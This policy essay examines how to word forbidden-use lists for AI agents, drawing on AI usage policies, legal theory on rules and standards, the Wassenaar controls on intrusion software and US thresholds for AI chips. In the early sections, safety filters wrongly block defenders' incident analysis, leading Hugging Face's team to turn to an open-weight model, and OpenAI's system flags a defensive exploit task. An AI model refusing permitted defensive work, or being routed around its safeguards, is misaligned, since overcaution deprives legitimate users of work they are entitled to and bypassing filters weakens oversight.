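# How to write lists of forbidden uses for general-purpose AI agents: lessons from export controls and dual-use research oversight

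## What a list of forbidden uses does and how it can miss

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a terminal. Given a goal, the agent might search the web, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, often with nobody approving the individual steps. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI contrasted older models that could finish a few lines of code in an editor with models that work autonomously "for hours or even days". Many agents are general-purpose, meaning that people can use them for many tasks the maker did not choose in advance. A firm that sells tax software has little need to tell customers not to break into a hospital's computers with it, but a firm that sells a general-purpose agent needs such a rule because the skills that let the agent repair a server also let it attack one.

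Companies and legislators have mostly answered with lists. An AI company puts its list in a usage policy, the contract terms that state what customers may not use its models for, and legislators put theirs in statutes. Each item on a list is called an entry, and its words or numbers determine what it covers. The lists vary a great deal. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, and the startup Writer's contained 14. Twenty-six policies explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation, but only seven explicitly mentioned weapons. A company can enforce its list by limiting or closing the accounts of people who break it, training the model to refuse, and running a classifier, a separate model that labels requests or outputs as allowed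 or disallowed. Klyman judged the policies difficult to enforce in practice and warned that strict enforcement can keep researchers out and limit beneficial uses.

### Why the same action can be lawful or harmful

Scanning a network means sending short messages to its machines to learn which ones answer and what software they run. A hospital's technicians scan its network to find weak points to repair, while a thief scans it to find a way in. The commands can be identical, but the scans differ in who asks for them, whether the hospital agreed and what happens next. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that defensive and offensive work in cybersecurity "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques".

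Safety filters can mistake defensive work for an attack. After an intrusion, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, set out to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events, which contained real attack commands. According to fdaudens, in *The Attack, the Defender and the Same AI Capability*, the security team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters classified the material as a request for help with an attack and blocked it. The team then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

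The right answer to some requests depends on who is asking. OpenAI illustrated its programme for verified security professionals with a defensive task, writing working exploit code for a published vulnerability to check that a repair holds. On the default version of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk. OpenAI has also conceded that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses".

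Officials in two older fields have struggled with the same problem for decades. The first field is export controls, the rules by which a state limits the transfer of goods, software and knowledge out of its territory for security reasons. Evans (2014) recounts in *Revising export control lists* that the ancient Greeks despised people who sold an enemy pitch and sails as well as weapons. Modern systems rely on long lists, most of which groups of states negotiate. The second field is the oversight of dual use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, such as work that makes a pathogen spread more easily. Both fields deal with things that have legitimate as well as harmful applications, and in both the authorities want most of the activity to continue. Evans suggests seeing export controls as a "trade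 enabler", since without licensing there would be no trade in sensitive goods at all. The comparison with AI is limited because an export official can examine an application before the goods leave the country, whereas an AI company has to answer most requests within seconds.

### What an entry can name

A drafter can define a forbidden use by an object, an action, a purpose or a user. The choice matters because an enforcer can observe some of these far more easily than others.

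Lists of forbidden uses have traditionally named objects. An entry might name a pathogen, a chip, a piece of intrusion software or, for an AI agent, a type of target such as a power station's control system. Such entries are comparatively easy to apply because an inspector can compare an object with its description. This approach works poorly for dual-use objects. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, sorted goods into those useful only in war, those of no use in war and those useful in both war and peace, and made the treatment of the third group depend on the state of the war. In 1909 states wrote this classification into the Declaration of London, but they could still move goods to a stricter list unilaterally. Evans reports that essentially all trade became contraband during the First World War.

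Entries that name actions work better for agents than for exports. An agent's work leaves a record of commands, visited pages and sent messages, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can read that record during the task. A classifier has a fair chance of detecting a network scan or a burst of bulk e-mail. It is much less likely to distinguish the hospital's technician from the thief, and an entry that names only the action applies to both.

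A use is usually harmful because of its purpose, which nobody can observe directly. An enforcer has to infer the purpose from what the user writes, which a dishonest user can easily make up, and from surrounding evidence, such as a request to hide the scan from the network's owner. The filters that stopped Hugging Face's team treated attack commands as evidence of an attacker.

A company knows who its users are only if it checks. An account name and a payment card reveal little. An employer's confirmation or a government document reveals more, but obtaining it costs money, takes time and reduces the user's privacy. Even a confirmed identity doesn't reliably show what the user intends to do, since an honest security firm may employ a dishonest tester.

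In practice, drafters combine these elements. An entry against "scanning a computer network without its owner's permission" covers an action, an object and the user's relation to the owner. The commands don't show whether the owner gave permission, so the user would have to prove it or the company would have to take it on trust. According to Evans, any export control system assumes that states can define the items, know whom to withhold them from, and control them. An AI company relies on similar assumptions. Hugging Face's switch to a downloadable model shows that control can fail even when a provider's definitions and filters are in place, although the people who got round the filters were the defenders.

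### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Because purpose is hard to see, drafters forbid something visible that tends to accompany it. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that serves its underlying justification in many cases and fails it in others. Legislators who want only responsible people to drive set the minimum age at sixteen, knowing that some younger people would drive safely and some older people do not. A restaurant sign reading "No dogs allowed" excludes a well-behaved guide dog but not a bear.

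A rule is over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to forbid, as with the guide dog, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that its purpose does give reason to forbid, as with the bear. A single rule can have both faults, as the driving age does. An entry on a list of forbidden uses can therefore block harmless work and still be too narrow to stop harmful work.

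The owner could let the guide dog in. Schauer calls decision-making particularistic when people treat a rule as a rule of thumb and set it aside wherever it fits badly. A rule in the full sense is "entrenched", meaning that the decision-maker has a reason to follow its terms even where the result is poor. Most real practice falls between these extremes. A police officer who may ticket only drivers above 55 miles per hour has little discretion, while an officer told to "ensure safe driving" has a great deal. AI companies face the same range of options. A classifier that blocks all exploit code applies an entrenched rule. A model told to weigh the likelihood of harm in each conversation is closer to the officer with discretion, and the company depends on the model's judgement, including its resistance to a plausible lie.

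Schauer also points to an asymmetry between the two faults. Admitting the guide dog seems to take less authority than turning away the bear under a sign that mentions only dogs, because people may fairly assume that whatever a list leaves out is allowed. Schauer grants that the size of this difference depends on which official errors one thinks worse. Even so, a customer has a real grievance if a company closes their account over something its usage policy doesn't list, but nothing to complain of if the company allows a harmless task that the policy forbids.

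### Precise rules and open standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, whose content the drafter fixes in advance, from standards, whose content somebody decides when judging a particular case. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A list of forbidden AI uses might likewise use a rule, such as "do not scan more than ten addresses that the user has not registered", or a standard, such as "do not assist with harmful reconnaissance".

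Each form has drawbacks. *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three wordings of a rule meant to make unsafe airline pilots retire. The first bars pilots from flying once they turn 60. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third uses tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. Diver judged them by transparency (whether the words have a settled meaning), accessibility (whether people can apply them easily) and congruence (whether the results match the policy's aim). The age limit is transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may keep some who should stop. The "unreasonable risk" wording matches the aim, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to use.

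Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, had already applied economics to the question, and Diver loosely followed their classification of the costs. More precision tends to raise compliance, since people can tell what the law requires of them, though a very intricate rule can lower it again. A precise rule takes less work to apply but usually more to write. Precision can either increase or reduce over- and under-inclusion, because enforcers are less likely to misread a precise rule, but its drafter may have drawn the line in the wrong place. In Diver's terms, greater transparency may replace errors of misapplication with errors of misspecification.

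Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically take more work to create, while standards take more work to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who later judges them. A rule is therefore worth the drafting effort when the same conduct recurs thousands of times, but a standard takes less work overall when the conduct is rare.

This reasoning is hard to apply to AI agents because the number of tasks is enormous, which favours rules, but the tasks also vary widely, which favours standards. A classifier can apply a vague standard to a million requests at far lower cost than human reviewers could, but only the enforcer benefits from that saving. Customers still have to guess in advance how the classifier will read the standard, and some will abandon lawful work rather than risk losing their accounts.

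A list can only be so precise, because general words have unclear edges. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but people could disagree about bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the "core of settled meaning" and the doubtful ones the "penumbra". He observed that people keep inventing new variants of familiar things, and somebody has to take responsibility for classifying them. An entry forbidding "malware" has the same problem. Ransomware falls in the core, while a harmless demonstration of a software flaw, or a remote-access tool that both thieves and help desks use, falls in the penumbra.

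The legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that a rule's wording could settle even the core cases. Schauer (2008) recounts in *Vehicles in the Park* that Fuller asked about a truck in perfect working order that forms part of a memorial, and argued that nobody could say whether the rule covered it without consulting the rule's purpose. If Hart is right, an AI company's classifier that works from the wording alone will get the central cases right and need help only at the edges. Fuller's view implies that it will sometimes misjudge requests that look like textbook violations, as the filters did with Hugging Face's attack logs.

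Drafters can also mix the two forms. In *Catalogs*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2015) use the word "catalog" for a list of named items followed by a residual phrase such as "and the like". Their example is a ban on leaving a "dog, cat, or another pet" unattended in a parked vehicle. Dog and cat owners know the ban covers them. A court may extend it to hamsters but not to alligators, however much the animal suffers, because people do not ordinarily keep alligators as household pets. The legislature therefore does not have to amend the law for each new animal, which Parchomovsky and Stein think legislatures very rarely manage to do.

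A catalog grows only by adding things that resemble what is already on it. In export control, a catch-all clause covers unlisted things because of their intended use, their user or their likely effect, even if they look nothing like the listed items. Such a clause needs a knowledge standard, which sets how much the exporter must know or suspect for the clause to apply. Without one, an exporter could break the law by selling an ordinary pump to a buyer who hid its intended use. A threshold is much more precise. It is a measurable value above which an entry applies, like the pilot's sixtieth birthday. Anyone can check it, but it stays fixed while the technology changes.

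### A worked example

The effect of an entry's wording depends heavily on how rare harmful tasks are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that customers give an agent 1,000,000 tasks in a month and 100 of them are harmful. A narrow entry, which forbids scanning a network while hiding the scan from its owner, stops 40 harmful tasks and 10 lawful ones. A broad entry, which forbids all network scanning, stops 90 harmful tasks and 10,000 lawful ones. The last column adds a carve-out, a written exception for named conduct, which applies to users who have shown that they control the network.

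| | Narrow entry | Broad entry | Broad entry with carve-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks stopped (of 100) | 40 | 90 | 85 |
| Lawful tasks stopped (of 999,900) | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 80% | 0.9% | 7.8% |

The narrow entry is right in 40 of its 50 stops, while the broad one is right in only 90 of 10,090, or slightly less than 1 in 100. Yet the broad entry does not look careless to customers, because it affects only 1% of lawful tasks. Nearly all its stops are mistaken because lawful tasks outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so 1% of the lawful tasks is far more than 90% of the harmful ones.

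Widening an entry can be worthwhile even when a low share of its stops are correct. Moving from the narrow wording to the broad one stops 50 more harmful tasks and blocks 9,990 more lawful ones, or about 200 lawful tasks for each extra harmful one. The broad wording is therefore worthwhile if the average damage from a harmful task that goes through is more than about 200 times the average cost of blocking a lawful one. If a wrongly blocked task costs a customer $20 in lost time, the break-even point is an average harm of about $4,000. A drafter could reasonably accept the broad wording for attacks on hospitals and reject it for nuisance advertising.

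The break-even ratio of lawful tasks blocked to harms prevented depends on how common harmful tasks are and whether attackers can go elsewhere. If 1,000 of the million tasks were harmful and each wording caught the same proportions as before, the ratio would fall to about 20 lawful tasks per harm. If half of the attackers whom the broad entry newly stops finished the job with another model, widening would prevent only 25 harms and the ratio would double to about 400. Companies can also detect wrongly blocked tasks more easily than missed harms, because blocked customers complain and staff can review a sample of stops, while a harmful task that passed unnoticed leaves no comparable trace.

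Compared with the plain broad entry, the carve-out lets through 5 more harmful tasks and 9,000 more lawful ones, so it is worth having unless one harmful task does more damage than blocking 1,800 lawful ones. But it is hard to write. Diver considered exempting especially robust pilots from the age limit and found that each way of defining them brought back one of the original problems. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, a test of lifting 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes has little to do with flying, and accurate medical tables are hard to use. Processing requests for exemption also uses many of the resources that a bright-line rule was supposed to save.

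All of these figures depend on the assumption that a "task" is a fixed unit. But an enforcer must choose whether to judge a single request, a session, an account or a whole project spread across several accounts. A request to list the machines on a network may pass, and so may later requests to explain a flaw in one program and to write a script that logs in, even though the three together amount to a break-in. An enforcer who judges single requests will miss users who split a forbidden task into such steps. Judging the whole project makes catching them more likely, but the company must then keep and read much more of every customer's work.

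## Export controls on hacking software: an entry that covered the defenders

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states with common export control lists for weapons and dual-use goods, added hacking tools to those lists. They wanted to restrict sales of spyware to repressive governments, but their wording also covered much of the work that protects people from spyware. They revised the wording in December 2017, and the United States first put a version into force in March 2022.

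Britain and France proposed the new controls, according to *Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones, 2021). One entry covered "intrusion software" and another covered systems that monitor internet traffic. European companies had been offering such products to governments that persecuted their critics. During the uprisings of 2011, protesters in Cairo found an offer for the FinFisher spyware in the offices of Egypt's state security service, and journalists found internet-monitoring equipment from the French firm Amesys in Tripoli. In joint comments to the US government, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, cited a wide range of evidence that exports of these technologies had facilitated human rights abuses (EFF, 2015).

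### The wording of 2013

The drafters defined intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified" to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which prevents a program from accessing the rest of the machine. The software must also either extract or alter data, or change the "standard execution path" of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. This definition covers spyware. It also covers exploits, which are code that uses a flaw to take control of a program, because a working exploit usually has to get past the same countermeasures.

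The list covered systems, equipment and programs specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, as well as the technology for developing such software, but not intrusion software itself. In a commercial spyware product, the console an officer uses to select a target and read the stolen messages was on the list, while the program hidden on the target's phone was not. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a law and policy site, that they meant to curb trade in the delivery systems and leave alone the malware and exploits that researchers often use legitimately. There was also a practical reason to leave intrusion software off the list, since anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop would otherwise have exported a controlled item.

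The technology clause largely defeated that plan. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of a product, and its definition of development ranges from design research to prototype testing. The information necessary to develop an exploit includes a description of the flaw and of how to get past the computer's protections. Vulnerability researchers, who look for flaws so that somebody can repair them, produce the same information. The clause therefore restricted the export of explanations of how to write an exploit, even though the exploit itself could be exported freely.

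The clause covered vulnerability research on a plain reading, so Hart's distinction between a rule's core and its penumbra (its clear and unclear cases) does not explain this mistake. A sharper definition of "technology" or "development" would only have made it more certain that the clause covered too much.

### "Specially designed", definitions and notes

Control lists rely on the phrase "specially designed" to keep ordinary products out. A web browser can deliver malware, but nobody designed it to, so it stays off the list. The US regulations define the phrase in two steps. The first covers any item whose development gave it the properties responsible for the listed function, and it can also cover parts or software for use with a listed item. The second exempts some of those parts and software, including ordinary fasteners and components that the maker developed for both listed and unlisted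 products. The British list puts defined terms in quotation marks but does not do so for "specially designed", so exporters there must rely on its ordinary meaning.

The phrase "specially designed" is useful because an official can check a product's design against documents and sales brochures without knowing what the buyer intends. But it doesn't distinguish between products designed for the same function. Security firms use penetration-testing tools to break into a client's network at the client's request and find its weak points. Such a tool may be designed to deliver and control intrusion software, just as a spyware console is, and the two differ mainly in whether the owner of the computer agreed. For AI agents, an entry limited by this phrase would instead cover too little, because it would miss a general-purpose agent that could carry out an entire break-in.

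Drafters can define a term once and use it in several entries, but an error in the definition affects all of them. Notes can then narrow an entry. A note to the 2013 definition excluded copy-protection software, programs that owners install to track or recover their devices, and debuggers and other tools that programmers use to examine software. Each exclusion named a type of product rather than an activity, so none of them helped a researcher whose work consisted of explaining flaws to other people.

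### The American proposal of 2015

Wassenaar members apply the lists through their own laws. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, proposed its version in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The rule would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada and removed nearly all the usual exemptions. The bureau confirmed that the entries included penetration-testing products, and that the technology clause included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". It would have refused licences by default for items with rootkit or zero-day capabilities. A rootkit hides an intruder's presence, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker has not yet had a chance to fix. Researchers who discover new flaws routinely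 handle zero-days, so the strictest treatment threatened some of the most useful defensive work.

The word "proprietary" made things worse. US export rules do not apply to published information, so a researcher could have posted the details of an unrepaired flaw publicly without a licence, but would have needed one to send them privately to an affected company in Germany. The rules can also treat sharing such details with a foreign colleague in the same office as an export.

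The Bureau of Industry and Security had some answers to these worries. It believed most of the products were already controlled because they used encryption, and it planned to issue broad licences for certain kinds of user and destination. It promised to look favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to commercial partners in allied countries. But a broad licence suits a company with known customers and a legal department better than a lone researcher, who doesn't know in advance whose product will turn out to have a flaw. The bureau also admitted that it did not know what the rule's effects would be, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

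The office received almost 300 comments. Its later summary in the Federal Register (2021), the US government's official journal, sorts the objections into three groups: the entries were too broad and described their targets inaccurately, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate transactions, and the technology clause could "cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, a paper by the academics Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), had predicted extensive harm to research and defensive software seven months before the proposal appeared. The wording was also hard for outsiders to apply. Access Now, another digital-rights group, wrote a long guide to the two entries and still told exporters to consult a lawyer and their national authority.

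Many critics shared the drafters' aim. Bratus and colleagues proposed alternative wording that they believed would still protect activists and dissidents, and EFF recommended ways to tailor the American rule. Other researchers wanted the controls repealed. Defenders of the entry could point to what the negotiators had intended, but that is little help to exporters, who have to comply with the text.

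### The 2017 rewording

Much of the problem was in the international text, so the US government renegotiated it with the other members in 2016 and 2017 instead of amending its own proposal. The members agreed on three main changes.

| Subject | 2013 wording | 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and software used with intrusion software | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" | "generation, command and control, or delivery of" |
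| Technology for developing intrusion software | No exception for research or defence | Carve-outs for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |
| Software that installs updates | No exception | Carve-out for tools limited to authorised updates |

"Communication with" intrusion software could describe almost any program that exchanges data with malware. Defenders write such programs to take over a botnet, a network of infected computers, and answer the machines' requests for instructions. The new wording, "command and control", is the security industry's term for directing malware remotely and fits a spyware console much better. *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (Grooten, 2017) described the change as a relief for botnet takedowns, though a defender who orders infected machines to delete the malware is arguably still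 commanding it. Grooten, who writes for the security publication Virus Bulletin, thought it sensible for the lists to cover digital weapons.

The exemption for updates applies only if the update runs solely with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and doesn't turn the updated program into intrusion software or one of the listed tools for handling it. Without the second condition, a spyware company could have shipped a harmless program and added the forbidden functions in an update.

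The carve-out for vulnerability disclosure covers identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, as long as the aim is to get it fixed. This definition combines an action, a recipient and a purpose. The recipient matters most, because an official can check whether the person who received the report makes or maintains the product. Cyber incident response is defined similarly, as exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it.

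### Three activities under the two wordings

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a router made in Taiwan and e-mails the manufacturer a description of the flaw, an explanation of how to defeat the router's protections and a short program that demonstrates this. Under the 2013 wording, the program was intrusion software and therefore not on the list, but the explanation counted as technology, and the proposed American rule would have required a licence for it. The 2017 carve-out exempts the explanation because the manufacturer is responsible for the repair. The carve-out does not apply if the researcher sends the same explanation to a friend in Berlin who studies routers but isn't involved in the repair. It also doesn't apply to a sale to an exploit broker, which seems right, but the wording makes no distinction between the broker and the friend.

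Suppose intruders break into a hospital's network, and a response firm shares what they left behind with analysts abroad. The malware on the hospital's machines is not on the list under either the 2013 or the 2017 wording. The firm's notes on how the malware evades antivirus software were listed as technology under the 2013 text, but the 2017 carve-out for incident response exempts them if the analysts are helping to deal with the incident. Intruders sometimes also leave behind the tool that delivered the malware or the program that controlled it. Both are on the list, and the carve-out doesn't cover them because it applies only to the technology clauses. A defender who sends either one abroad is exporting a controlled item, even though the attacker wrote it.

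Whether the sale of an interception system to a police force needs a licence depends on how the system works. If it infects suspects' phones and lets officers control the spyware, both wordings cover it and no carve-out applies. If it intercepts calls over the air between a phone and a mast, a separate entry for mobile interception equipment applies. If it monitors internet traffic, it falls under the other 2013 entry, but only if it does all of the following: analyse traffic on a carrier-class network, such as a country's main internet backbone, extract and index the content, search it by details that identify a person, and map that person's contacts. The police can still buy a listed system if the seller gets a licence. When the seller applies, officials can consider how that particular police force behaves, which no drafter could have written into the entry.

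The internet-monitoring entry drew far fewer comments in 2015 than the one for intrusion software. Fewer companies may make such systems, but the entry's wording probably helped too, since hardly any defensive product performs all the functions it lists. However, a seller can avoid such a narrow entry by leaving out one function. US rules partly close that gap by also prohibiting the export of equipment that the exporter intends someone to combine with other equipment into a listed system.

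### The American licence exception of 2021

In October 2021 the Commerce Department adopted the 2017 wording and added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. A licence exception lets exporters send listed items to some buyers, for some uses, without applying for a licence, as long as they meet its conditions. The items stay on the list, whereas a note to an entry takes conduct off the list altogether.

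The permission applies to most of the world, but not to a few countries under near-total US embargo. It also generally excludes government users in a much larger group of countries of concern, and private users in some of those countries. Those private users can still receive items for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, and banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of American companies get favourable treatment. The rule also partly deals with the hospital's recovered tool. It defines "digital artifacts" as items found on a system that show how somebody used or compromised it, and allows limited sharing of these artifacts with police and courts in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.

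Under the last condition, an exporter cannot use the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item to affect the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of information or systems without authorisation from the owner, operator or administrator. The entry's technical definitions never mentioned authorisation. Police do not ask suspects for permission before infecting their phones with spyware, so on a plain reading the seller of such spyware cannot use the exception, even for a sale to a close ally, and must apply for a licence.

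The department expected very few licence applications. It estimated that about 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries would qualify for the exception and about 50 would need a licence. With another 120 applications under existing entries, the total was 170, at a paperwork cost of $2,520. These were projections from general trade statistics, because nobody had counted exports of hacking tools before. One commenter called the cost a gross underestimate, arguing that the rule's complexity would add to it, but the department replied in the Federal Register (2022) that nobody had supplied data or a different figure.

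### How far the repair worked

The new rule drew 12 comments, compared with almost 300 in 2015. That suggests the rewording met the most serious objections, though some critics may have tired of the subject after six years. The list no longer covers private reports to foreign vendors, which were the clearest case of over-inclusion.

The entry still covers some defensive work. Commenters told the department that researchers also share information unrelated to repairing a specific flaw, and that the carve-outs' definitions did not include work to prevent incidents. They asked it to exempt the routine sharing of exploits for security purposes. The department refused to widen the carve-outs. It replied that much of what the commenters described, such as information on attackers' techniques or on which products contain flaws, had never been controlled, and it promised to explain this in published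 guidance, which helps, although a cautious company lawyer will still read the rule first.

Another commenter warned that companies would have to check whether a foreign researcher had links to a government before discussing a flaw, which would discourage cooperation with bug bounty hunters, freelancers whom companies pay to report flaws. The department agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement, arguing that people acting for the governments of concern could otherwise obtain the tools. The two sides disagree more about which risk to accept than about wording, because any exception broad enough to cover an anonymous freelancer could also be used by a government agent posing as one.

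Adding exceptions also created new mistakes. Several people complained about the double negatives in the rule, which restricted a permission and then exempted some users from the restriction. The October 2021 text also accidentally allowed exports of any cybersecurity item to police and judicial bodies in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. The drafters had meant to allow only digital artifacts, and they corrected the text in May 2022.

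They also closed a loophole between two entries. American rules generally classify a hacking tool with certain encryption functions as an encryption product, which has its own licence exception. A seller could therefore have escaped the condition about unauthorised use by adding encryption to a tool. The department added the same condition to the encryption exception for penetration-testing tools and similar products. The overlap still confuses exporters, and a guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) addresses several questions about how to classify penetration-testing tools.

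The wording has since been stable. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* date from December 2025, and the British list in force that month still has the 2017 phrases and carve-outs. The entry took more than eight years to reach American law, where the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* shows that, as of August 2026, the licence exception had not changed since May 2022.

There is much less evidence on whether the control stopped the sales that prompted it. Public records of licence refusals would help, but they would miss companies that never applied. The available evidence looks discouraging. In July 2023 the US government put four spyware companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* names them as Intellexa companies in Greece and Ireland and Cytrox companies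 in Hungary and North Macedonia, and says they were listed for trafficking in exploits used to gain access to information systems. Greece, Ireland and Hungary all belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so in the US government's view, companies based in three member states were still trading in such products nearly ten years after members had agreed to control them.

That doesn't prove the wording failed. A listed product can be sold lawfully with a licence from a national authority, and a government that wants to support its spyware industry can grant one however well the entry is drafted. We can't tell from the Entity List announcement whether these companies applied for licences, received them or avoided the requirement. The American blacklisting restricts what the four companies can buy from the United States, but authorities in the countries where they operate still control their exports.

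## Export thresholds for AI chips: keeping a list current

The intrusion software entry failed because its wording covered both defenders' and attackers' work. A numerical limit is less ambiguous, but companies can sell products that fall just outside it. In October 2022 the United States used two numerical limits to restrict which AI chips companies could sell to China. Within about a month NVIDIA, the leading designer of those chips, was offering one just outside the limits, and the government took almost a year to respond.

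### The two conditions of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Some older rules applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a forbidden use, and the Bureau argued that China's merging of civilian and military industry made such uses harder to recognise. A rule based on a measurable property of the chip avoids this difficulty, because an exporter can check that property without knowing anything about the buyer.

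The new entry, numbered 3A090, covered a chip only if it met two conditions. The first was a processing score of 4,800 or more. An exporter calculates the score by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

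The second condition was interconnect speed, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, excluding most memory chips. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and a chip with a slow link spends time waiting for the others' results.

The rule required exporters to use the highest figures the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so checking took almost no work. CoCom, the Cold War committee that preceded the Wassenaar Arrangement, had made checking much harder for computers. Evans recounts that it invented a measure called composite theoretical performance, which no company used, so manufacturers had to take new measurements to find out whether their products were on the list.

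### A chip built to the line

NVIDIA's data sheet for the A100, a datacentre chip, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. The chip's score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the first threshold, and its link speed meets the second. The A800, NVIDIA's replacement for Chinese customers, also performs 312 trillion operations per second, according to Lenovo Press, which publishes product guides for Lenovo's servers. But its link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. Since the entry required both conditions, the slower link was enough to keep the A800 off the list.

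NVIDIA told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The entry also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a software lock that a buyer could remove would not have exempted the chip.

Exporters using brochure figures still needed instructions on which one to use. NVIDIA's data sheet for a workstation version of the A800 lists 623.8 trillion operations per second, about twice Lenovo's number. The larger figure appears to count a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The rule required exporters to leave that shortcut out. Otherwise, two exporters using different brochures for much the same chip could have calculated scores of 4,992 and 9,981.

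Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip* (2022) appeared on 8 November, 32 days after the bureau released the rule. But the government had already told NVIDIA by letter in August 2022 that the A100 and comparable chips needed a licence for China, and the company said the A800 went into production in the third quarter.

This was legal, and keeping a chip just under a limit serves the rule's purpose if the limit is in the right place. But the A800's link speed had been cut by a third while its arithmetic speed was unchanged, and engineers can partly make up for a slower link by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The bureau later concluded that chips below its thresholds offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

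### The revision of October 2023

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it was fixing the rule by removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter. NVIDIA had designed its chips for China around that parameter, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough by itself to put a datacentre chip on the list, and the A800 scored 4,992.

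If the rule had only dropped the second condition, customers could still have avoided the controls by connecting a larger number of smaller chips, each scoring less than 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest tier of the entry now covers chips that score at least 4,800, as well as chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of at least 5.92.

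HMC Tech's hardware database page *NVIDIA A800 Specs* gives the A800 an area of 826 square millimetres. Its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04, so it meets the second test as well as the first. If NVIDIA had cut the design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 6.04 and the entry would cover all three. Four equal chips would score 1,248 each and fall outside the entry, because the density test begins at 1,600. The buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips, with extra boards and cabling.

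Changing "and" to "or" made the entry much harder to design around, because a seller now has to stay under every threshold instead of just one. The 2013 entry for internet-monitoring systems still applies only to products with every listed feature, so a seller can avoid it by removing one. But a list of alternatives also covers more harmless products. The bureau excluded chips that score under 4,800 and are neither designed nor marketed for datacentres, which exempts many gaming chips. It also created a lower tier for moderately powerful datacentre chips, which a seller could export to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for objections.

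The 2022 rule had also covered items "elsewhere" on the US control list that met or exceeded the new performance figures. Exporters complained that they would have to test products listed under different headings, such as encryption equipment. The bureau also corrected this, replacing the phrase with named paragraphs in nine existing entries. It tightened the instructions for calculating the score after commenters showed that the original notes allowed several methods. One commenter had warned that smaller companies unable to follow the rule would "over-comply" and stop lawful exports. The bureau denied that only a handful of experts could understand its rules, but it simplified the calculation.

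### The H20 and the H200

Chipmakers could design around the revised thresholds too. The lower tier began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 on an area of about 814 square millimetres, a density of 2.9, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification. It also had very fast memory, which helps a great deal in running a trained model, but the entry did not cover memory speed.

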